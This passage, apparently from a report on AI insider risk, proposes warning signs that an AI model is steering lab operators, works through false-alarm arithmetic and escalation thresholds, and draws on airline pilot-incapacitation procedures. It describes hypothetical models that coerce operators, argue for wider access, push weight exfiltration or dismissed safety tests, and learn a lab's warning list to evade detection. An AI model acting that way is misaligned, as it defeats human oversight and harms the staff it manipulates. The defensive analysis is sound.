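Clean finances and good morale should therefore count very little in an operator's favour. The classic signs still have some use, because an operator who accepted an inducement might have unexplained money, and a model could exploit a grievance. Stress may also matter if a lonely or exhausted operator relies on a model for company, but nobody appears to have tested this on lab staff.

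### Signs of compromise by an AI system

No one appears to have published a tested list of signs that an AI system is steering an operator. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), Martin and Mercer observe that most people who work in security give little thought to AI, and that most AI specialists pay equally little attention to insiders. The list below is therefore a proposal. Because compromise involves a breach of duty, the list focuses on how people use their authority. The item about access comes from Martin and Mercer's example of an AI system that persuades a manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its work otherwise.

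A sign with little weight is recorded but leads to no further action unless another sign appears. One with moderate weight justifies a private question, and one with heavy weight justifies opening an inquiry at once.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How much it should count |
|---|---|---|
| Asking to waive a check on one model | The check does not suit that model, or a deadline is close | A little if someone else decides; heavily if the operator skips the check without asking |
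| Widening a model's access because the model asked | The task really does need it | A little if the operator may grant it and records why; heavily if not |
| Hiding conversations with a model | Embarrassment, a private matter or a confidential test | Moderately; heavily if the rules required a record and the conversations affected a decision |
| Moving data at a model's suggestion | Routine file handling | Not at all within approved systems; heavily if the data leaves them |
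| Being unable to give independent reasons for a decision | Tiredness, trouble explaining, or a habit of relying on the model | Moderately, if it persists after the operator has had time to check the evidence |
| Holding strong opinions about a model | The operator has thought about it and believes it | Not at all |
| Using a model heavily | The job requires it | Not at all |

A request to waive a check is a warning sign mainly when it concerns a single model. Someone who thinks a test is faulty would normally want it fixed for every model, unless the fault affects only one. The request is also fairly safe, because another person has to approve it. An operator who openly argues for an exception is acting much as a conscientious employee would, and the organisation should take care not to punish them for it. It can ask someone who has not used the model to decide whether to grant the exception.

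Hidden conversations need similar care. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their doubts about their managers, and they may delete these exchanges for reasons unrelated to the model's release. An investigator can often ask whether a conversation concerned a work decision without asking to read the rest. Sharing every log is weak evidence that an operator isn't compromised, since an operator who has been deceived will share them willingly.

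Data movement is the easiest sign to judge, because the team can see where the files went. An AI agent may suggest copying files dozens of times a day, and most of these suggestions will be sensible. If an operator sends a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, the organisation should stop the transfer whatever the reason. Whether the model suggested the transfer matters later, when the team decides what kind of case it is dealing with.

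A lack of independent reasons is probably the most useful sign of deception, because deception produces few others. It is also the easiest sign to misread. Suppose an evaluator has dismissed an alarming test result as an error in the test. When a colleague asks how she knows, she gives a fluent technical explanation, but all of it comes from the model that failed the test. The colleague should ask what evidence she has that the model did not supply, such as a rerun on another machine or the opinion of whoever wrote the test. If she has none, they can gather some that afternoon, and it may show that she was right.

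How well an operator can explain a decision is a poor guide to whether the model has compromised her. A persuaded operator may have rehearsed the arguments with the model for weeks, while one with sound judgment may have relied on a hunch from experience that she cannot put into words. An engineer who lets a model write most of her code may be unable to explain a particular change. If half of her team could not explain such a change either, that would be a serious weakness in the team's work, but not a reason to suspect her personally. The investigator should compare her with colleagues who do the same job.

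The team should also avoid counting warning signs separately when they have the same cause. An evaluator who has spent six months on a single model will, because of that assignment, use it heavily, have strong opinions about it and ask for more exceptions on its behalf than anyone else.

### Opinions and heavy use

A compromised operator may well say that the model deserves to be free, so an organisation that gives no weight to operators' opinions loses some information.

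At least when deciding whether to open an inquiry, a lab should consider what an employee has done and disregard the employee's opinions about models. Labs employ evaluators to form such opinions, including unwelcome ones. If a remark about a model's welfare could start a case, employees would stop making such remarks. Waiting for an act also adds little risk as long as other controls are working, because an employee cannot release a model or delete a test result merely by holding an opinion. The National Insider Threat Task Force similarly tells American agencies not to collect or keep information that relates only to protected activities such as speech or religion.

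Unlike an opinion such as "This model is a person," a stated plan such as "I'm going to copy it somewhere safe before they retrain it" announces a breach of duty and should count heavily. Once an act has opened an inquiry, the team can reasonably consider what the operator has said about the model, because those statements may help explain the act.

Heavy use of a model measures an operator's exposure to it. An organisation may use it to decide where to put extra protection, such as rotating evaluators between models or sampling more of their decisions for review, as long as these measures apply to everyone in the role. Heavy use is more informative when it doesn't fit the operator's work. One research chemist in the Carnegie Mellon collection downloaded 15 times as much data as the next heaviest user before he left for a competitor, and the data had nothing to do with his research. Similarly,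 ten hours a day with a model would be worth a friendly question if the operator has no assignment to use it, but means little if she is testing it.

### Making it safe to report

Colleagues who noticed a spy's odd behaviour have often mentioned it only after the arrest. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, some thought it too minor or did not recognise what it meant, and others did not know how to report it or did not want to be a "snitch". Gardner and colleagues warn that employees who think an insider-risk programme is trying to catch them may hide their own behaviour and stop reporting anyone else's.

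Operators have even more reason to keep quiet about themselves. Admitting that a chatbot changed your mind is embarrassing, and at an AI lab it might make people doubt your competence. Yet the operator may be the only person who knows it happened. There is little direct evidence on how to encourage such reports, so the following measures are proposals too.

The simplest approach could be to routinely ask whoever signs off a decision about a model whether that model's own arguments or analysis affected the decision. Because everyone answers the same question, people can say yes without implying they did something wrong, and a reviewer then knows which claims to check independently.

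For anything more worrying, the operator needs someone outside their line of management to approach. The Task Force requires a reporting channel that only members of the insider-threat programme can see, though it need not be anonymous. A lab could adopt the same rule and publish in advance what happens after a self-report. For example, a colleague might recheck the affected decisions and the operator might work with a different model for two weeks, with no loss of pay and no entry in a performance review.

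Operators who are being coerced need a further promise from the lab. If a model has threatened to reveal an operator's affair, for example, the lab should promise not to investigate the affair or hold it against the operator. The operator would still have some reason to fear exposure at home, but much less reason to fear it at work. The promise is harder to make if the secret is itself misconduct, such as a false expenses claim, but the lab could at least say that coming forward will count in the operator's favour.

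The lab should not promise immunity for deliberate sabotage or for concealing serious harm, and it needs to state these exceptions from the start. If employees see the lab break a promise to one person, they are unlikely to trust its next promise.

Self-reports will miss many of the worst cases. A deceived operator does not know there is anything to report, and a captured operator may stay silent or admit to something small to seem open. An operator who self-reports should therefore receive lenient treatment for what they disclose, but their other decisions should still go through the usual checks.

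The reports are also useful when compared with each other. If three operators describe the same persuasive argument from the same model within a week, the team should examine the model before questioning any of them further.

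## Setting thresholds for false alarms and missed cases

Even a good warning sign will flag some operators who aren't compromised and miss some who are. Making the sign easier to trigger reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, and making it harder to trigger does the opposite. An organisation needs better evidence to reduce both. The best-known worked example concerns lie detectors.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

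The US Department of Energy has used polygraph tests, which infer lying from bodily measures such as heart rate, to screen laboratory staff for spies. In the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists calculated the results of screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a hypothetical test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. They thought real polygraph screening was less accurate than that. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

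| Share of spies the test is set to catch | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

At the most sensitive setting, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies, but 1,598 loyal employees also fail. At the least sensitive setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 spies pass. That setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% achieved by calling everyone loyal.

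The results are poor here more because spies are rare than because the test is inaccurate. If the same test, at its most sensitive setting, were used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,800 would fail and 4,000 of those would be guilty.

The National Research Council concluded that agencies should use a failed screening test, if at all, only to trigger a detailed investigation, not as a basis for action against the employee. The committee also worried that many officials seemed to believe a pass cleared someone of suspicion. At the least sensitive setting, 0.08% of those who pass are spies, only slightly less than the 0.1% among everyone tested.

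The department's polygraph programme later shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false accusations in total, but a failed test is more likely to identify a real spy only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

### What a flag means

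The calculation behind the table is Bayes' rule, and it works for any warning sign. Let π be the base rate, s the share of compromised operators who show the sign, and q the share of sound operators who show it. Among N operators, πN are compromised and sπN of those show the sign, while (1 − π)N are sound and q(1 − π)N of those show it. The probability that a flagged operator is compromised is the number of compromised operators who show the sign divided by the number of all operators who show it. N cancels, leaving

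P(compromised | sign) = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

Suppose a lab has 2,000 operators, 2 of them compromised, and a warning sign appears in 80% of compromised operators and 1% of sound ones. On average, the sign flags 1.6 compromised operators and about 20 sound ones. A flagged operator therefore has only about a 7% chance of being compromised, even though the sign is 80 times as common among compromised operators as among sound ones.

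Suppthe lab also requires a second sign, independent of the first, that appears in 80% of compromised operators and 5% of sound ones. On average, 1.28 compromised operators and 1 sound operator show both signs, which raises the probability that a flagged operator is compromised to about 56%. But the lab now misses an average of 0.72 of its 2 compromised operators. Of these, 0.4 never showed the first sign, and 0.32 showed the first but not the second. If the lab required a third sign of the same sensitivity, it would miss about half of its compromised operators.

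If the base rate were ten times lower, a lab of this size would have 0.2 compromised operators on average, or one across five such labs. The first sign would still flag about 20 uncompromised people but only 0.16 compromised ones, so a flagged person would have a 0.8% chance of being compromised. Someone who showed both signs would have an 11% chance.

Engineers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it in software that detects network intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. In *Facade*, a 2024 paper on Google's system for detecting insider threats, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues write that rates above 1% would produce too many alerts for the system to be usable in a company with more than 100,000 employees.

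In the imaginary lab, 1% is 20 people, and a small team could talk to all of them. But that assumes the lab checks for the sign only once. If it checks every month, and false alarms fall at random, about 11% of sound operators (some 227 people) will trigger it at least once in a year. A false-alarm rate is therefore of little use unless it states the period it covers.

A single accuracy score can also hide a high false-positive rate. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of language models as insider-threat detectors, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on F1, a common summary of accuracy, but DeepSeek's false-positive rate was 2.1% and Llama's was 81.3%. A lab buying such a detector should first ask for its false-positive rate.

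### When a rung is worth using

Whether 7% is high or low depends on what the organisation plans to do about it. Let p be the probability that an operator is compromised, a the harm of applying a rung to a sound person, and b the harm that the rung averts if the person is compromised, after subtracting the rung's own costs. Applying the rung does expected harm of a(1 − p) and expected good of bp. It is worth doing when bp exceeds a(1 − p), which rearranges to

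p > a / (a + b).

Medical researchers derived the same rule decades ago for deciding when to treat an uncertain diagnosis, but doctors have not used it widely. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the doctor should operate when the probability of cancer is above 20%.

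Suppose that a compromised operator would do 200 units of harm, and that either a private question or a suspension would prevent it. The question does 1 unit of harm to whoever receives it, so a = 1, b = 199 and the threshold is 0.5%. The suspension does 50 units of harm, so a = 50, b = 150 and the threshold is 25%.

In the imaginary lab, a randomly chosen operator has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, which justifies neither step. An operator with one sign, at 7%, should get a question but not a suspension. At 56%, an operator with both signs should be off sensitive duties. The totals bear this out:

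| Policy | Harm to sound operators | Net harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Question everyone with the first sign | 20 | 318 |
| Suspend everyone with the first sign | 999 | 240 |
| Suspend everyone with both signs | 50 | 192 |

This is the formal case for an escalation ladder. A lab that can only suspend operators must either ignore everyone who shows a single sign or do more harm than good. If it also has a milder response, it can act on weak evidence and reserve suspension for strong evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a similar pair of thresholds for medicine. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between.

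The example overstates how much harm a private question prevents. If a question prevented as much as a suspension, nobody would need to be suspended. It is fairer to compare each rung with the one below it than with doing nothing. Suppose that having a colleague countersign the operator's approvals does 10 units of harm itself and prevents 100 of the 200 units that a compromised operator would cause. Moving from there to a suspension does another 40 units of harm and prevents another 100, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of compromise is above 40%, rather than the 25% that comes from comparing suspension with doing nothing. The better the middle rungs work, the more evidence a lab should want before it suspends someone.

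On the other hand, the formula undervalues the ladder's lower rungs because it leaves out what the lab learns from them. Doctors can screen people with mediocre tests because a better test often follows, but the National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph had no such follow-up. An AI lab does have one, since it can rerun the safety test that the operator dismissed, which is much easier than finding out whether someone is lying. But the National Research Council also found no serious studies of security screening that combined several methods, so the argument for a ladder is based on arithmetic and the medical analogy rather than trials.

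A more basic complaint is that nobody can measure a and b. The National Research Council declined to recommend numerical cost-benefit analysis for polygraph policy, partly because there was no scientific basis for putting staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy on one scale. That complaint is correct, and the units above have no meaning outside the example. A lab can instead ask its managers how many sound operators they would suspend in order to suspend one compromised operator. An answer of three corresponds to a suspension threshold of 25%, and a willingness to question 199 sound operators for each compromised one corresponds to a questioning threshold of 0.5%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, similarly suggest reading the threshold as a preference. Managers will still disagree, but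 they can do so before any particular operator is under suspicion.

Whoever estimates p should also ignore the stakes. An investigator may feel surer that an operator is compromised because the operator has access to model weights, but that access affects only b. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine, in which doctors count the same outcome in both the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment.

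### Signs that share a cause

The jump from 7% to 56% assumes that the two signs are independent. Often they aren't, because a long assignment to one model can produce several signs at once. Suppose that 40% of the sound operators who show the first sign also show the second, instead of 5%. Then 1.28 compromised operators and 8 sound ones show both signs, so the probability that an operator with both is compromised is 14%, too low for a suspension. If the figure is 80%, the second sign leaves the probability at 7%.

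Repeated observations of the same person may also not be independent. Pollanen (2025) estimates in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* that a year of daily observations can be worth only about six independent ones if a person's behaviour stays similar for a month at a time. The estimate is rough, but a lab that counts 30 late-night sessions with a model as 30 separate pieces of evidence is clearly overstating its evidence.

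A long list of signs can produce many false alarms even when the signs are independent. Pollanen imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches 15. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about one in 30 decillion, but the chance of matching any 15 is about 1 in 4,400, enough to flag 226 people in a city of a million innocents. If the imaginary lab used 50 signs, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and opened an inquiry when an operator showed two particular signs, it would investigate 0.2 sound operators on average. If any two signs were enough, it would investigate about 180.

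These false alarms would also be unevenly distributed. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of equal size. In one, heavier surveillance makes a match on each attribute four times as likely, and that neighbourhood gets about 23 times as many false alerts. In a lab, evaluators would get the most false alerts because their work with models leaves the most logs.

The lab should use a short list of signs, fixed in advance, and set the false-alarm rate for each sign by comparison with people in the same job. It should also look for its second piece of evidence somewhere the first could not have influenced. If the first sign is a skipped check, the second piece of evidence might be a rerun of that check by someone who has not used the model and doesn't know what the first person concluded. The National Research Council noted that polygraph examiners who see earlier verdicts will agree with each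 other more but will probably be less accurate.

### When the possible harm is enormous

Some operators could help a dangerous model escape the lab's control. If b is a million units instead of 150, the threshold for a suspension falls to 0.005%. All 2,000 operators have a higher probability than that of being compromised, even before they show any sign of it, so the formula would suspend them all. There must be an error in the reasoning that leads to this result, but it isn't obvious where, because the harm might really be that large.

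Part of the answer is that *a* grows too. The National Research Council counted the loss of essential staff, through false accusation or fear of it, as itself a threat to national security. It cited several hundred unresolved polygraph cases at the CIA that effectively suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years, and devastated morale. A lab that suspended its evaluators over tiny probabilities of compromise would have fewer people left to notice a dangerous model. So *a* is larger than the formula's user probably assumed, though perhaps not large enough to offset a catastrophe.

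The better answer is to reduce b by other means. Most of the catastrophic harm would come from a few acts, such as copying weights out of the lab, releasing a model or deleting the records of a failed test. If the lab always requires a second person's approval for these acts, whoever the operator is, then suspending one doubtful operator averts much less harm, because that operator could not have done the worst things alone. If this brings b back down to 150, the threshold returns to 25%. Aviation similarly tolerates a risk of about one per cent a year that an airline pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. The National Research Council likewise favoured making espionage harder to commit over trying to identify spies. The safeguard is weaker if both approvers rely on the suspect model, so at least one of them should decide without it.

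A lab could then cap its restrictions by how reversible they are, though this is a proposal, not an established practice. If the lab had only a probability that an operator was compromised, it would impose only restrictions that it can lift quickly and that expire unless someone renews them, however high the stakes. It could hold a transfer for an hour, require a countersignature for a fortnight or move someone to other work on full pay. Dismissal would require findings about what the operator did. The cap prevents a very large guess about b from justifying restrictions of any severity. False positives would still cause harm, because even a short suspension does some damage that reinstatement won't repair.

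Under the cap, a compromised operator will sometimes keep their job longer than the lab would like. This is tolerable only if the controls on irreversible acts work, so a lab without those controls should build them before debating thresholds.

### Guessing the base rate

The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the ratio of false alarms to correct ones far more than the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it. It also noted that nobody ever knows the base rate in screening, though it can be roughly bounded. The committee could draw on decades of arrests for spies, but AI labs have no such record, and data from consumer chats and persuasion experiments don't support a defensible range for the base rate among operators.

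The usual remedy is to vary the guess and see whether the decision changes. The table does this for the two hypothetical signs and the three base rates suggested earlier for ordinary times.

| Assumed base rate | Probability after one sign | Probability after both signs | Evidence that justifies suspension at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 11% | More than both signs |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 56% | Both signs |
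| 1 in 100 | 45% | 93% | One sign |

A private question after one sign is worthwhile at all three base rates, so the lab can ask it before agreeing on a rate. The lab must agree on one before suspending anyone, because whether suspension is worthwhile depends on the base rate.

Under this rule, the evidence for a response must be at least (a/b) × (1 − π)/π times as common among compromised operators as among sound ones. For a suspension, that is 33 times at a base rate of 1 in 100, 333 times at 1 in 1,000 and 3,333 times at 1 in 10,000. The two signs together are 1,280 times as common, which is enough at the first two rates but not at the lowest. To justify a suspension there, the lab would need to see something that sound operators almost never do, such as sending weights to an outside server without approval. More examples of ordinary odd behaviour are unlikely to be enough.

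The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the base rate. Because nearly all staff are uncompromised, the share of all staff who show a sign is a good estimate of the share of uncompromised staff who show it. Kantchelian and colleagues use the same approximation. A lab can therefore test a sign on last year's records, with names removed, before using it on anyone. If 8% of staff show a sign that the designers expected in 1%, the designers should drop or tighten it.

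Sensitivity is harder to estimate because a lab has few or no known cases to learn from. Google had 15 employees pose as attackers and use their own access to look for sensitive data. With ten audits a day, its system found three or four of the 15. That is impressive among more than 100,000 people, but the system still missed most of the attackers. A lab could run a similar exercise with staff who pretend that a model has won them over, though they may behave quite differently from people who have been deceived and believe they are doing their job. The 80% sensitivity assumed for the imaginary lab is probably too high.

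### A model that learns the signs

The National Research Council worried that the most serious offenders, such as spies, would have the strongest reasons to learn how to beat a polygraph, and it could find no research that settled whether examiners would notice. An operator compromised by an AI system may not need to learn anything, because the model could help them avoid detection. A model that has read the lab's list of warning signs could give the operator reasons that sound independent, or it could slant its summaries instead of asking for wider access.

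If this cut the sensitivity of both signs in the imaginary lab from 80% to 20%, the first sign would flag 0.4 compromised operators along with the usual 20 sound ones. Only 0.08 compromised operators would show both signs, so the lab would miss 1.92 of the 2. The lab could not detect the change from the flags, since nearly all of them come from sound operators anyway. A model could also do the opposite and lead a strict evaluator into behaviour that gets her suspended.

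Keeping the list secret helps a little, but models read much of what a lab writes, and staff need to know the rules they work under. It is safer to rely on signs that a model cannot suppress without giving up its goal. A model trying to get its weights out of the lab needs someone to move them, and one trying to pass a safety test needs someone to record a pass. The lab can announce that it rechecks a random sample of these decisions while keeping the selection unpredictable. The National Research Council thought that random testing probably deters people better than scheduled testing, and random rechecks also reach operators who show no signs.

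Detectors built for human insiders need adjusting too. Google's system ignores an unusual action if several people in similar jobs did something similar at about the same time, since there is usually a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe because they assume that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption fails when a model talks to the whole team, because it can make the same argument to everyone in an afternoon. If several operators at a lab make the same odd decision about the same model, the lab should be more suspicious of the model, even if it is less suspicious of each person.

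The system also cannot detect harmful actions that look just like the person's everyday work, and this limit matters more here. Marking tests as passed is routine for an evaluator, so only someone who looks at a test again will find out that it was wrongly passed.

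## Taking over within minutes, as flight crews do

Rechecking a wrongly passed test can often wait until the next day, but a colleague who sees an operator sending model weights to an outside server may have only minutes to act. Airline crews train for a similar problem. If one pilot stops flying safely while landing, the other has to notice, decide and take the controls before the aircraft reaches the ground, often without knowing what is wrong.

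### Obvious and subtle incapacitation

*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation), distinguishes obvious from subtle incapacitation. The rest of the crew can see obvious incapacitation, such as a collapse, immediately. A pilot with subtle incapacitation may look well and keep flying, but worse than usual, and may not realise that anything is wrong. According to Transport Canada's *Pilot Incapacitation*, the usual causes of subtle incapacitation include lack of oxygen, low blood sugar, extreme fatigue, alcohol and drugs, and the symptoms may appear only under high stress or workload.

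For operational purposes, ICAO defines incapacitation as any physical or mental state that harms performance. A captain may be missing altitudes because of a minor seizure, a sleepless night or a failing marriage. These can look the same to the copilot, who has to respond to each in the same way.

The closest match to a compromised operator is what ICAO calls cognitive incapacitation, in which a pilot is confused or obstinate "while physically able and vocally responsive". The chapter cites two reports that pilots sent to NASA. In one, a captain twice descended through his assigned altitude, by 400 and 500 feet, and reacted slowly despite all the standard callouts and extra warnings from the other pilot. In the other, a pilot saw one captain make altitude errors throughout a month of flights and had to remind him even to sign paperwork. Such incidents usually form a pattern, and in hindsight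 there has often been plenty of warning.

*Pilot Incapacitation Revisited* (Orlady, 1984) called controlling cognitive incapacitation the newest challenge. The 2012 edition of ICAO's manual still lists it as a goal, and notes that training in recognition and handover seems to work less well for mental incapacitation than for physical. Aviation's success is therefore best established for physical incapacitation, which resembles an operator compromised by an AI system less than mental incapacitation does.

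### From a callout to a landing

The procedure depends on both pilots knowing what should happen next. *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990) recommends a detailed briefing before each critical phase of flight, because it gives each pilot a standard for judging the other. Without that briefing, a copilot who sees an odd descent has to guess whether the captain has a reason for it.

During the approach, one pilot flies while the other watches the instruments and calls out deviations. In an example from Flying's *The Human Factor*, the aircraft sinks below the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct path down. The monitoring pilot calls "Half-dot low and increasing" (a dot is a mark on the instrument's scale). The flying pilot should answer "Correcting" and do so. If the aircraft keeps sinking, the monitoring pilot calls "One dot low and increasing". If there is still no effective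 correction, the monitoring pilot says "I have the controls" and climbs away to try again.

Pilots call this the two-challenge rule. ICAO's version, the two-communication rule, triggers suspicion rather than takeover. Crew members should strongly suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two verbal communications, or to one if the aircraft has deviated significantly from its standard procedure or flight path. Transport Canada uses a similar trigger for action. It advises treating every case as complete incapacitation because nobody in the cockpit can tell how impaired a pilot is.

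In all three versions, talking is not enough. A pilot who answers "Correcting" while the aircraft keeps sinking has failed the challenge.

The rule also sets a point at which to stop asking. Flying's columnist had taught it to a US Navy radar officer, who was later in the back seat of an F-14 fighter when the pilot lost control. The officer asked twice whether the pilot had control, got no positive answer and ejected them both. They hit the water four seconds after their parachutes opened. He said that without the rule he would have asked once more. One grateful student's account is weak evidence that the rule works in general, but the temptation to ask again is easy to recognise.

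Challenging a captain is hard for a junior pilot. Besco quotes a line from a satirical code that copilots at one airline kept: "The Captain may not always be right but he is always the Captain." He argued that copilots cannot be expected to improvise and need a rehearsed series of steps, from noticing something odd to taking command. In the mid-1990s he proposed four levels of wording, known as PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency). A copilot might first ask whether the captain means to descend further, then point out that the aircraft is below its assigned altitude, then say that the descent is unsafe and has to stop. Finally, the copilot warns of immediate danger and then takes over.

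The airline also has to back the copilot. American Airlines had a rule, already more than 25 years old when Besco wrote, that made first officers (copilots) responsible for telling the captain whenever they thought the aircraft was in jeopardy. The captain could ignore the advice but could not order them to stop giving it. The rule as quoted protected speaking up but gave no authority to take over. Besco noted that a captain could take the controls by saying "I've got it", while copilots had no universally accepted equivalent. Under Transport Canada's guidance, whichever pilot is still fit says "I have control".

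ICAO's plan after the takeover is to control the aircraft first, then deal with the incapacitated pilot, then reorganise the cockpit and land. Transport Canada warns pilots not to let concern for a sick colleague distract them from flying. They should use only as much restraint as an immediate threat requires, then get help to slide the colleague's seat fully back and lock the shoulder harness, so the colleague cannot fall onto the controls. ICAO prefers to move the colleague out of the cockpit and into the care of the cabin crew. The remaining pilot tells air traffic control, chooses an undemanding approach and lands, leaving the diagnosis to doctors on the ground.

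### How quickly a colleague notices

Much of this procedure grew out of simulator experiments. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* describes a series of 81 simulated incapacitations, which showed that pilots needed a way to detect subtle cases early and an organised way to handle them. The two-communication rule provided the early detection, and the three-step plan provided the organised response.

The best-known experiments are by Harper, Kidera and Cullen at United Airlines. They first studied obvious incapacitation, then published a study of subtle incapacitation in 1971. In the second study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a set point on final approach, in simulated bad weather. Detection took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, with an average of 1.5 minutes, according to *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* by Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024). An airliner on approach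 typically descends about 700 feet a minute, so it would lose roughly 1,000 feet in 1.5 minutes.

The same study appears to be the source of a figure that pilots often repeat. In Flying's version, about 25% of copilots would let a captain continue even a radically unstable approach if his incapacitation was not obvious. The psychologist Clayton Foushee's 1984 summary of the experiment says that about 25% of the simulated flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take control. The original figure is therefore a share of flights in one airline's simulator more than fifty years ago, not of copilots in general. It also includes first officers who noticed the problem too late, whereas the popular version implies that all of them deferred to the captain.

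A much larger British study had a far better result. In 1984 Chapman, an airline's medical director, reported on more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations simulated at critical moments during pilots' routine checks. About 500 were combined with another major failure, as a worst case. Of the roughly 800 without another major failure, only 1 in 400 ended in a simulated crash.

Training probably explains some of the difference between 1 in 4 and 1 in 400, since ICAO began requiring incapacitation training in the 1970s. But pilots at a routine check also expect something to go wrong, which may explain some of it too. An AI lab that rehearsed its response to a compromised operator would have the same problem, because staff who expect a drill will watch more closely than usual.

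### The one-per-cent rule

No medical examination can guarantee that a pilot won't fall ill in flight, so regulators must decide how much risk to accept. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* derives the one-per-cent rule by starting from the accident rate. Late in the twentieth century, several countries were approaching one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours, and some adopted that as their target. They allotted a tenth of it to human failure and a tenth of that to medical incapacitation, or one fatal accident per billion hours.

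Incapacitation causes an accident only if it happens at a bad moment and the other pilot fails to take over. In a one-hour flight, the first and last three minutes are critical, or 10% of the time. The rule assumes that 1 in 100 incapacitations in those minutes is fatal, which is deliberately more pessimistic than Chapman's 1 in 400. If r is a pilot's chance of incapacitation per hour, then

r × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000,

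so r can be as high as one in a million. There are 8,760 hours in a year, which makes the yearly limit about 0.9%, rounded to 1%. The calculation counts only one of the two pilots. If both are at the limit, the chance that one of them becomes incapacitated in a given hour is two in a million.

The table recalculates the limit under other assumptions.

| Share of incapacitations that come at a critical time | Share of those that end in a fatal crash | Highest acceptable yearly risk per pilot |
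|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 400, as in Chapman's study | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1 in 100, as the rule assumes | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1 in 4, as in the 1971 experiment | 0.035% |
| 100% | 1 in 100, as the rule assumes | 0.09% |

If copilots still failed as often as in 1971, an airline could accept only a twenty-fifth of the present risk. The last row of the table matters most for an AI lab. Stomach upsets happen more or less at random, so most occur during cruise, but a model steering an operator could wait for the day of a release decision. A lab that copied the one-per-cent figure without meeting its assumptions would accept far too much risk.

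Official figures suggest that pilots are mostly within the limit. Rutten and colleagues put medical incapacitation in flight at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, although the underlying American study covers 1993 to 1998. They also cite newer estimates for sudden and complete incapacitation, with upper estimates of 0.06 per million hours for pilots aged 25 to 34 and 1.04, right at the limit, for those aged 55 to 64. From 1993 to 1998, five pilots on scheduled American airlines died in the cockpit, and none of the deaths led to damage or an operational incident.

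Pilots report far more incapacitation than the official rate suggests. In late 2023, Rutten and colleagues surveyed European pilots and used 6,300 responses. On average, respondents had taken control because of a colleague's total incapacitation about once per 10,000 flight hours, more than 200 times the official rate, and because of subtle incapacitation about once per 1,667 hours. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, a few extreme answers raised the averages, and pilots who had experienced a colleague's incapacitation may have been more likely to respond. Many respondents also counted fatigue, including colleagues who fell asleep, which official definitions usually leave out. But nobody systematically records partial incapacitation, so the official rate is a poor measure of subtle cases.

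### Three cases with a conscious pilot

The procedures work best when the impaired pilot is passive. In three well-known cases the pilot was awake and active, and the outcome depended mainly on who could reach the controls.

On 9 February 1982, Japan Air Lines Flight 350 was seconds from landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport when the captain pushed the nose down and put some of the engines into reverse. The first officer pulled back on the controls while the flight engineer tried to restrain the captain, but the aircraft hit the shallow water of Tokyo Bay. Twenty-four of the 174 people on board died. The captain had previously been off flying duty with a psychiatric complaint. Because of his mental illness, the authorities did not hold him criminally responsible.

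His colleagues recognised the danger and acted almost immediately, so neither better detection nor more assertive wording would have helped much. A mechanism that prevented the act might have helped. A DC-8's crew could reverse some engines in flight, which most modern airliners are built to prevent.

The first officer of JetBlue Flight 191 had more time. On 27 March 2012, on the way from New York to Las Vegas, the captain began to talk incoherently about religion and told the first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas. When he left the cockpit, the first officer brought in an off-duty JetBlue captain travelling as a passenger, and they locked the door. The flight's captain tried to get back in, passengers held him down, and the aircraft landed safely in Amarillo, Texas. A court later found the flight's captain not guilty by reason of insanity.

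A rule triggered by silence would have missed this captain, who was talking a great deal. The first officer judged him by what he said and did, without needing to know the cause of his behavior. He also avoided a struggle over the controls by acting while the captain was out of the cockpit.

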